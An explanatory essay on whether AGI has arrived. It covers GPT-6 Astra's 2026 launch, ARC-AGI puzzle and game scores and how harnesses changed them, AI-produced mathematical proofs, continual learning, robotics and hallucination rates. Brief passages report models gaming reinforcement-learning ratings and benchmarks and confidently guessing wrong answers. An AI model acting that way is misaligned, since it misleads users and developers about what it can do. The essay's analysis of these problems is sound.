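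### OpenAI's statement of September 2026

Whether AGI has a definite arrival date became a practical question on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman gave his personal opinion that the company had reached AGI, and he ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fortune (2026), he said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.

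OpenAI itself did not declare that it had built AGI. Its written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the term only in the names of benchmarks. When reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The trigger was a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which a declaration of AGI would have changed Microsoft's entitlements. The two companies revised the agreement in April 2026, and Willison (2026) concluded from the new terms that the clause no longer applied. A declaration in September, unlike one a year earlier, would have had no legal consequences.

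Brockman didn't commit to a definition either, and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the claim to OpenAI's charter, whose definition of AGI requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had not shown that Astra met this definition. The announcement gave no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work, and the professional tests it did include give the claim little support. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 50% on OpenAI's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. Some of these were large improvements (the previous model scored 18.1% on AutomationBench), but OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison.

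Several researchers rejected the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. Information Age quoted Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also expect such failures, but would deny that they prove a lack of general intelligence. Both views can be right, because a single failure is enough to refute a claim about all abilities, but not to show that Astra falls short of the charter's definition, which requires only "most" work.

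Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised the definitions of AGI. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so whether a machine meets the charter's definition could change with the labour market even if the machine stayed the same. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 test Astra had nearly completed, called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

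Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's chips, wrote that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here. He said that people at his company talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Altman has therefore given up the idea of a threshold for AGI but kept the linear model, in which every system has a place on a single scale.

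### Many narrow systems working together

If general intelligence is a collection of abilities, perhaps no single machine needs to have them all. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, developed this idea in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He imagined many systems, each with a limited job such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking another system's work. Some would build new systems when someone needed something that no existing one could do. Together, the systems could do anything a general AI could, although none of them would be a general agent with aims of its own.

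Companies already work this way with people. No employee of an aircraft manufacturer could design and build an airliner alone. But each employee has general intelligence and constantly uses it to handle work that no job description covers. A collection of narrow systems has nothing that can do this. Suppose it has a suitable service for 90% of the steps that come up in practice. If the gaps fall at random, it has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of being able to complete a 20-step project. With services for 99% of steps, the chance is 82%. Drexler answers that the collection would build missing services as needed, but a system that can recognise any unfamiliar need and build something to meet it sounds a lot like a general one.

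Developers have mostly done the opposite. One language model now translates, summarises and answers questions, tasks that used to require separate programs, because training one model on all of them worked better than building a program for each. Drexler was partly right, though, because language models make up for some of their weaknesses by using other programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, and developers often divide a large job among many copies of a model. The result is a general system that coordinates specialised ones, which makes it even harder to say which machine people should measure.

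### Thresholds that need no definition of intelligence

Forecasters can accept most of this and still make forecasts. They don't need to know what intelligence is to ask when AI will be able to replace a particular research team. A company could take the people off a project for six months and see whether AI kept the work going at the same pace and quality. That test needs no universal scale of intelligence, because the team's work determines how much programming, memory and judgement it requires. As part of a bet, Marcus has likewise specified in advance what would count as AGI, naming ten requirements.

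A forecaster who uses such a threshold still has to specify how much supervision the AI may have, what it may cost and which team it has to replace. Reaching one threshold is also weak evidence that the system is close to another, since a system that replaced a team of programmers might be no closer to replacing a team of nurses.

Uneven abilities also make these dates harder to predict. Suppose a research team's work needs three abilities, and AI reaches the required level in the first in 2027, the second in 2029 and the third in 2036. The average of those dates is about 2031, but AI can't replace the team until 2036. A forecaster who extends the trend in the fastest-improving ability will be nine years early. But the company may reorganise the work so that a few people supply the missing ability, and most of the team could lose their jobs well before 2036.

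Even Narayanan, who expects no sudden change when AI can do every individual task in most office jobs, thinks one threshold deserves attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference in July that AI systems able to improve themselves could make the future unlike the past, although he didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his note on software, he singles out a more specific case, a closed loop in which AI develops its own successors without people. He argues that governments could regulate this more easily than they could regulate superintelligence, since they would only have to find out whether people were still involved.

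## Whether gains on trained tasks carry over to unfamiliar ones

A system that has replaced a team of programmers is closer to replacing a team of nurses only if some of its skill carries over to work its developers never trained it to do. If skill usually carries over, the continuum claim is roughly right, and progress on narrow tasks is also progress toward general intelligence. If it doesn't, developers could train systems for one task after another and still have none that could handle a task nobody had anticipated. In 2023 Goertzel expected language models to fail in this way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect skill to carry over to some tasks but not to others that seem to us just as similar to the trained ones.

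It is hard to tell who is right, because a model trained on much of the internet has seen something like almost any question a tester can think of. It may answer correctly by working the problem out or by recalling a similar one. Testers therefore need problems that don't closely resemble any in the training data. Two good sources are newly invented puzzles and mathematics that nobody has done yet.

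### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" that the field had been measuring skill when it should have been measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by giving a learning program an enormous amount of practice. Skill gained in either way doesn't show how the system would handle a task its developers hadn't foreseen.

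Chollet's full definition is quite technical, but for a single task it comes down to roughly this:

learning efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the test differs greatly from anything the system has met before. Chollet's measure of intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, averaged over many tasks. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in 2017 and became stronger than the best existing program. A player who started with the same knowledge and reached the same strength after 44,000 games would have learned a thousand times as efficiently.

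If Chollet is right, a rising score such as METR's time horizon may reflect more practice rather than more intelligence. But the denominator in his definition is a guess for humans, because nobody can say how much knowledge evolution has built into a newborn child. Efficiency is also not always important. A hospital that wants its scans read accurately has little reason to care how many scans the system trained on. Efficiency matters most when there is hardly anything to practise on, as is usual with a new task.

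### What the ARC-AGI puzzles and games test

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the rule is that black cells completely enclosed by green turn yellow, while those inside an outline with a gap stay black. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that small children grasp, such as objects and simple shapes. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

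ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and people take about five minutes on each. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody explains the rules or the aim. In the public game ls20, the player has to discover that moving over certain tiles changes a symbol, and that the symbol must match the one at the exit. Random key presses complete the easy first level about once in 355 tries, but the designers made later levels almost impossible to complete by luck.

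The scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency by counting actions. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores

(h / a)²

for that level, up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. Low scores therefore make models look more helpless than they may be, since one that finished every level of every game with three and a half times the human number of actions would score only 8%.

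The human standard is also higher than the average tester's performance. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

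ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives language models' early scores on the first test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 (preview version) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
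| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Winner of the annual contest | 24% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | December 2026 | Winner of the annual contest | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with a provider adapter |
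| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% with the standard harness |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% with the standard harness, 100% with a provider adapter |

The winning programs run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the big companies' models. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in December, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. In the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, the best team reached 72.56%, and nobody won the grand prize.

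A high score on the first two tests is weaker evidence of general intelligence than Chollet intended. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is no longer very unfamiliar to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers meant it to. It found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a grid of bare numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the foundation's prompt had included neither the colours nor the name of the test.

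Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, close to what Claude Opus 4.5 scored a year earlier. Nobody would call a network that small a general intelligence. A high score on these puzzles doesn't show that a system can do anything else, though a low score can reveal a weakness in a system that seems able to do everything else.

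ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. Developers can see only 25 of its games, and the designers deliberately made the 110 private ones harder and of a different kind. But this does more to stop a model from memorising particular games than to stop a developer from training the model on thousands of invented games in the same format.

### What each harness supplied

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's July score of 7.8% on ARC Prize's test hard to believe, because the same model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, and had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's staff looked at how ARC Prize ran the test and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters,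 the oldest moves disappeared too.

OpenAI then ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has become too long instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game afresh every turn. (This doesn't mean it had overtaken Claude Opus 5, which got its 30.2% on the harder private games.)

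ARC Prize had good reason to use a plain harness, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of the people writing software for it. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at zero on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Existing models then scored about 99% on the public games without any change to their weights, although the team reran games with weaker scores using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

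Zeng and colleagues' harness supplies a human-designed method for investigating an unknown game, while OpenAI's settings supply only memory. Chollet accepted this difference and, according to The Decoder, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for the test, and testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the provider adapter. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

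ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that, with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose with more thinking, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at each of these settings and cost less to run. In the standard runs, the model probably spent much of the extra thinking recovering ideas that the harness had discarded. A person playing the game remembers why they made their last move, so the 99.9% is the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games. The 62.7% still helps show how well the model decides what to write down, which matters in any job too long to fit in its memory. Other models have the same weakness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8% without the adapter.

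Neither score reflects how much computation was used, because the test counts only moves in the game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games. ARC Prize assumes that a human tester attempts nine games in an hour and a half, which at $30 an hour would cost $5 a game. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, so it learned efficiently from what it saw. But a model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, so computation can produce this kind of efficiency, much as practice produced AlphaZero's skill.

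### A longer ladder or a new kind of machine

In the spring, the leading models had failed at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts and found that the models often correctly identified what a single action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked. They lacked a good world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that can be used to predict and plan. By September, ARC Prize had observed Astra writing the rules of each game as logical statements and inventing its own shorthand to track where things were. ARC Prize called this a noticeable step change in what leading models can do.

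Chollet had expected a leading model to saturate the test about a year after its release, depending on how much developers targeted it. One did so in six months, and he said the speed of progress would surprise a lot of people. He revised his forecast for this benchmark, not for AGI, but the result matters because he designed the test to expose what he thought the models lacked.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus wrote that he had campaigned for nearly a decade, often against great hostility, for AI systems that use symbolic world models, and that seeing an OpenAI product build them was "extraordinarily vindicating". However, he did not accept the result as proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

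Marcus can fairly claim to have identified something important. His critics can reply that he and others who wanted symbols in AI usually proposed combining neural networks with separate symbolic machinery, whereas Astra's symbols appear in text that the model writes for itself. If Astra has no other symbolic machinery, intelligence needs symbols, but engineers don't need to build them in. Marcus points out that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so the question is open.

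The history of ARC-AGI-1 is the best recent evidence for the ladder argument. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers made language models vastly larger, but the score rose only five percentage points in four years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, models that answer without working through intermediate steps were still doing badly on the test in March 2026. Larger models also needed a way to reason at length before answering, but developers added one to the same kind of network within a few years.

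Astra looks like a further extension of that network. In July, Zeng and colleagues had already obtained similar behaviour from older models by instructing them to write out the rules, so Astra's advance may largely be that it does this unprompted. This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's prediction in the spring that the best general ideas would start out in harnesses and end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning had. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar approach in a contest entry, which runs a freely available model on limited hardware and has it keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to many small design and training choices, none decisive alone.

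This is good evidence for the version of steady progress in which inventions accumulate. It also rules out one candidate for Brooks's missing rocket, the ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, but only for environments like ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize acknowledges that these games are small, that each has a fixed goal and that the same action always has the same effect. Astra scored much lower on professional tests in the same month, which suggests that near-perfect play in unfamiliar games did not bring comparable success at office work.

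### New results in mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a useful check on the puzzle results because an AI system can't have memorised a proof that doesn't exist yet. AI systems solved several famous open problems in the autumn of 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds becoming infinite. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part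 of the idea.

People certainly contributed to what followed. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, produced with a great deal of help from AI, that the flow can break down without any outside force. Faisal reports that Alpöge also worked with Anthropic's Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

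The result on matrix multiplication is the hardest to explain as repetition of the training data. The usual way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Decades of research had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, which means that doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 for very large matrices. Outside researchers have since proved again that the method works. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, whereas a system that merely repeated what experts believed would have tried to prove a different answer. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, adds that the exponent has a formal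 version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

These results refute the claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already found out. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task because, although the answers were new, the models' training had included an enormous amount of mathematical text and a great deal of practice in the subject. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in the spring that reasoning models can automate any field that the underlying model already knows well and that has an exact way of telling right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the results are consistent with the foundation's view that the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge. Its claim that machines able to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach looks much less safe now.

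Before the proofs, people had also chosen the problems over many decades, partly because solutions would be worth having. They had stated the problems precisely enough for a machine to work on and built the proof checkers. Proof checkers such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement means what mathematicians intended.

The famous successes can also make the systems seem more reliable than they are. When testers gave GPT-6 Astra and other models a set of 68 hard mathematical problems, only Astra solved any. It solved two in the main run, for under $250 of computation each, and five in all after repeated attempts that cost more than $220,000.

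### Where nobody can check the answer

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years. A search on this scale makes sense only if something can pick out the right answer at the end. If 10,000 independent attempts at a proof each have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and a proof checker will find it. If the task is instead to devise a good policy for a school, with the same number of attempts and the same odds, and the best available judge wrongly approves one bad proposal in a hundred, the judge will approve about a hundred bad proposals and at most a few good ones, with no way to tell them apart.

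If a better model succeeds in half of its attempts, the same judge approves about 5,000 good proposals and 50 bad ones, so an approved proposal is 99% likely to be good. The mathematical results are therefore stronger evidence about work that is hard to check to the extent that they came from good ideas early on rather than enormous searches. The Navier–Stokes effort looks like an enormous search, while the two problems that Astra solved for under $250 each look more like the result of good early ideas.

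Exact checking matters even more in training than in use. If the ratings in reinforcement learning are wrong, the model learns to produce whatever gets high ratings. This would explain why models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming. It also fits the weakness in judgement that METR found in November. Philosophical arguments have no exact checker, and developers can't safely use models to grade them in training while models remain worse at it than people.

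Defenders of steady progress can answer that the division between checkable and uncheckable work is not sharp. A proof can be checked quickly, while a test of a new drug takes years, and a program can pass all its tests and still have a fault that appears only in use. For work in between, developers can pay experts to write marking schemes, or build simulated offices in which a program records whether the job got done. Each new checker allows systems to be trained on more kinds of work. The ARC Prize Foundation agrees that this will happen, but expects companies to do it field by field, starting where data is available and the return is good. Systems would then become broader because people kept adding tasks they could do, and they would still be unprepared for tasks no one had foreseen.

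The foundation contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not limited by domain knowledge, but that overstates human ability. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts develop trustworthy intuitions only in fields that are regular enough to learn and where they get good feedback. Doctors who never find out what happened to their patients can grow more confident for years without becoming more accurate. Still, people can do useful work in a new job after a few weeks with little feedback, and games with fixed rules and theorems don't test this ability.

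Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will test what its designers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The designers will need a way to score ideas that nobody has had before. If they can automate the scoring, developers will be able to use it to train models too.

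## What today's systems still lack

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but its weights don't change as it plays. Unless the software around it saves notes, it has to work out the rules again the next day. People keep much of what they learn at work without trying. Most lists of what AI still lacks include continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training ends. They usually also include learning from less data, acting in the physical world and being reliable.

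### Learning on the job

Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term AGI has distracted people from continual learning. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn it as needed. His goal is something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a machine would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter at first, but might after a few years of learning.

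Developers have mostly relied on the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a window of a million tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 750,000 English words, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. That is enough to hold a company's whole handbook. But Carbon wrote an average of 123,000 tokens per task in the firm's tests, so its output from about eight such tasks would fill the window. After that, the software running the model has to summarise the earlier text or save notes in files.

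Notes can store much of what a new employee learns in the first months, such as who approves invoices and which supplier always delivers late. They have some advantages over memory, since people can read and correct them, and thousands of copies of a model can share one set. They are much worse at storing skill. A violinist who woke up each morning with no training but an excellent diary of past lessons would still play badly. Notes also help only if the model recorded the right things, and the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that Astra often didn't.

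The alternative is to keep adjusting the weights, but new training tends to damage what a network already knows. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. By the end it had largely forgotten how to add one. Developers limit the damage by mixing old material with new, but this makes retraining a large job that they do for everyone at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a lesson from users could in principle reach a new release within about ten weeks. An office assistant is expected to learn a colleague's preferences much faster than that.

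Continual learning is also hard to track. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale includes long-term memory, but none of the more than forty benchmarks listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page appears, from its description, to measure whether a model gets better at a job over several weeks. The improvements visible to users, such as longer context windows, better summaries and files the model writes for itself, all extend known methods. Whether they will be enough depends on how much of a job people can write down, which probably varies widely between an accounts department and an operating theatre.

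### Learning from less

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3, its leading model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. A year later the gap had grown, as the Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to train its Qwen3 models.

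LeCun argues that counting words understates what a child takes in. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

which is about as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model. On this view, children learn a lot because they get a lot of data, most of it visual. But children who are born blind receive none of that visual data and still learn to talk and reason, so the number of bytes can't be the main explanation.

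Sutskever says today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever says the models resemble the first, only more so. Evolution may explain part of the gap between models and people. Sutskever accepts that it has probably helped people a great deal with seeing and moving, but doubts that it did so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people may "just have better machine learning, period", because they learn these subjects quickly and reliably too.

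He also suggests why this doesn't show up in test scores. Developers choosing tasks for reinforcement learning can take ideas from the benchmarks they want to do well on at release. If the resulting skill carries over poorly to other work, scores will rise faster than usefulness. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

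Sutskever concludes from this that general AI needs new research. He says that companies could improve their systems between 2020 and 2025 by scaling up a known method, but text for pretraining is finite, and he doesn't believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. The research needn't take long. He points out that the first transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, needed at most 64 of the chips of 2017, so the next important idea may also take little computing power to test. He says he has views on what the principle is but can't discuss them. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach, so he stands to gain if the old one stops producing improvements.

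Critics can object that Sutskever is comparing the wrong things. A model that has finished pretraining can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, much as an adult can. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, the enormous quantity of text it uses is less surprising. Sutskever grants that pretraining is an attempt to fill both roles, but says that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data understands what they know more deeply than a model does and doesn't make the mistakes models make.

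The events of 2026 fit both positions. Models get vast amounts of practice in mathematics, which could explain the new proofs. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is harder for Sutskever to explain, unless heavy computation between moves accounts for it. A better test would be whether a system can learn a trade with few written records and no automatic scoring in the few weeks that a new employee gets.

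### Acting in the physical world

As a remedy, LeCun proposes having machines learn world models from video and other sensory data. Predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A text model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, is both unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun therefore trains one network to turn video into a compact summary and another to predict the summary of a missing part from the remaining parts, so the system doesn't have to predict details like the leaves.

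A robot can then plan with the predictor by trying out actions in simulation. If s is the summary of what its camera sees now, g is the summary of a picture of the goal, and P is the predictor, the robot looks for the actions a1 to an that make

‖P(s, a1, …, an) − g‖

as small as possible, meaning that the predicted result looks as much like the goal as it can. It performs the first action, looks again and plans afresh. In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, his colleagues there released a system of this kind called V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories that it had never seen, it managed to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts.

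That is an encouraging result for a new idea, because robot recordings are scarce and video is plentiful. But it doesn't yet solve the problem of data efficiency. A million hours is about sixty times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, and a four-year-old can do far more with a toy than move it.

Most robot companies have instead adapted the methods behind chatbots. They use human demonstrations to train a model that turns images and instructions into movements. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October report by MIT Technology Review, describes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics as one of the most advanced of these systems. Such robots can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics said the idea that more data will fix this is fundamentally flawed.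 LeCun said at Davos in January that none of the companies building humanoid robots knows how to make them smart enough to be useful. The best sign to the contrary came from the company Physical Intelligence, whose π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without being trained to.

Language models are also getting better at directing robots. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the first scores from a trial version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks because the leading models can now do most of the basic ones. These scores are evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's claim that what worked for language does not work for robotics. They are weaker evidence about dexterity,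 since a model can plan a task sensibly while the robot's hand still has to do the hard part.

Progress in robotics is unusually hard for outsiders to judge. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT for people to try, so they rely on demonstration videos. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, made a similar complaint in 2018 about a robot that assembled IKEA furniture after graduate students had worked on it for months. He quoted Alexander Kleiner, who left a university for the vacuum cleaner company iRobot and found that his research had covered a handful of environments, while the company's robots had to work in millions of homes.

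Brooks also argues that robots' poor dexterity is partly a control problem. He says that a person using a cheap plastic reach-grabber, which has two fingers, one motion and no sense of touch at the tips, is more dexterous than any robot hand ever built. If so, better control could achieve a lot with existing hardware, and AI might improve control quickly. Brooks doesn't expect it to. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* predicts that robot dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

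How much physical skill matters for general intelligence depends on the definition. A paralysed mathematician is still intelligent, and a definition limited to cognitive abilities can leave out physical skill. But LeCun's argument is about understanding. He thinks a system that can't predict what will happen when it pushes a cup understands little about cups.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

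Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions from law, medicine, software and other fields, and records what they do when they don't know the answer. Its figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November was 59%, against 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, and it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The actual definition is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

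so the questions that a model answers correctly don't count at all. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. With a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30, and declines or only partly answers the remaining 12.

A model that knows more has fewer opportunities to guess, so the rate has to be read alongside the number of correct answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures marked "about" in the table can be calculated using this score.

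| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 59% | about 12% to 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Argon, but about one in eight of its answers is wrong, compared with one in 24 of Argon's. A researcher who checks every answer would get more out of Fable, but someone with no way to check might prefer Argon, which declines to answer more often.

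The rate has changed quickly, though not always for the better. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives less guessing as one reason that model rose in the firm's overall ranking. But on the current version of the test, OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

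These swings suggest that guessing has more to do with how developers train a model than with a missing ingredient. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model gains by guessing however unsure it is. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. As Artificial Analysis argued at the launch, most benchmarks have used the first rule, which has encouraged companies to build models that attempt every question. Google's results show that a company can use known methods to make a model guess much less, even if the model then gives fewer correct answers.

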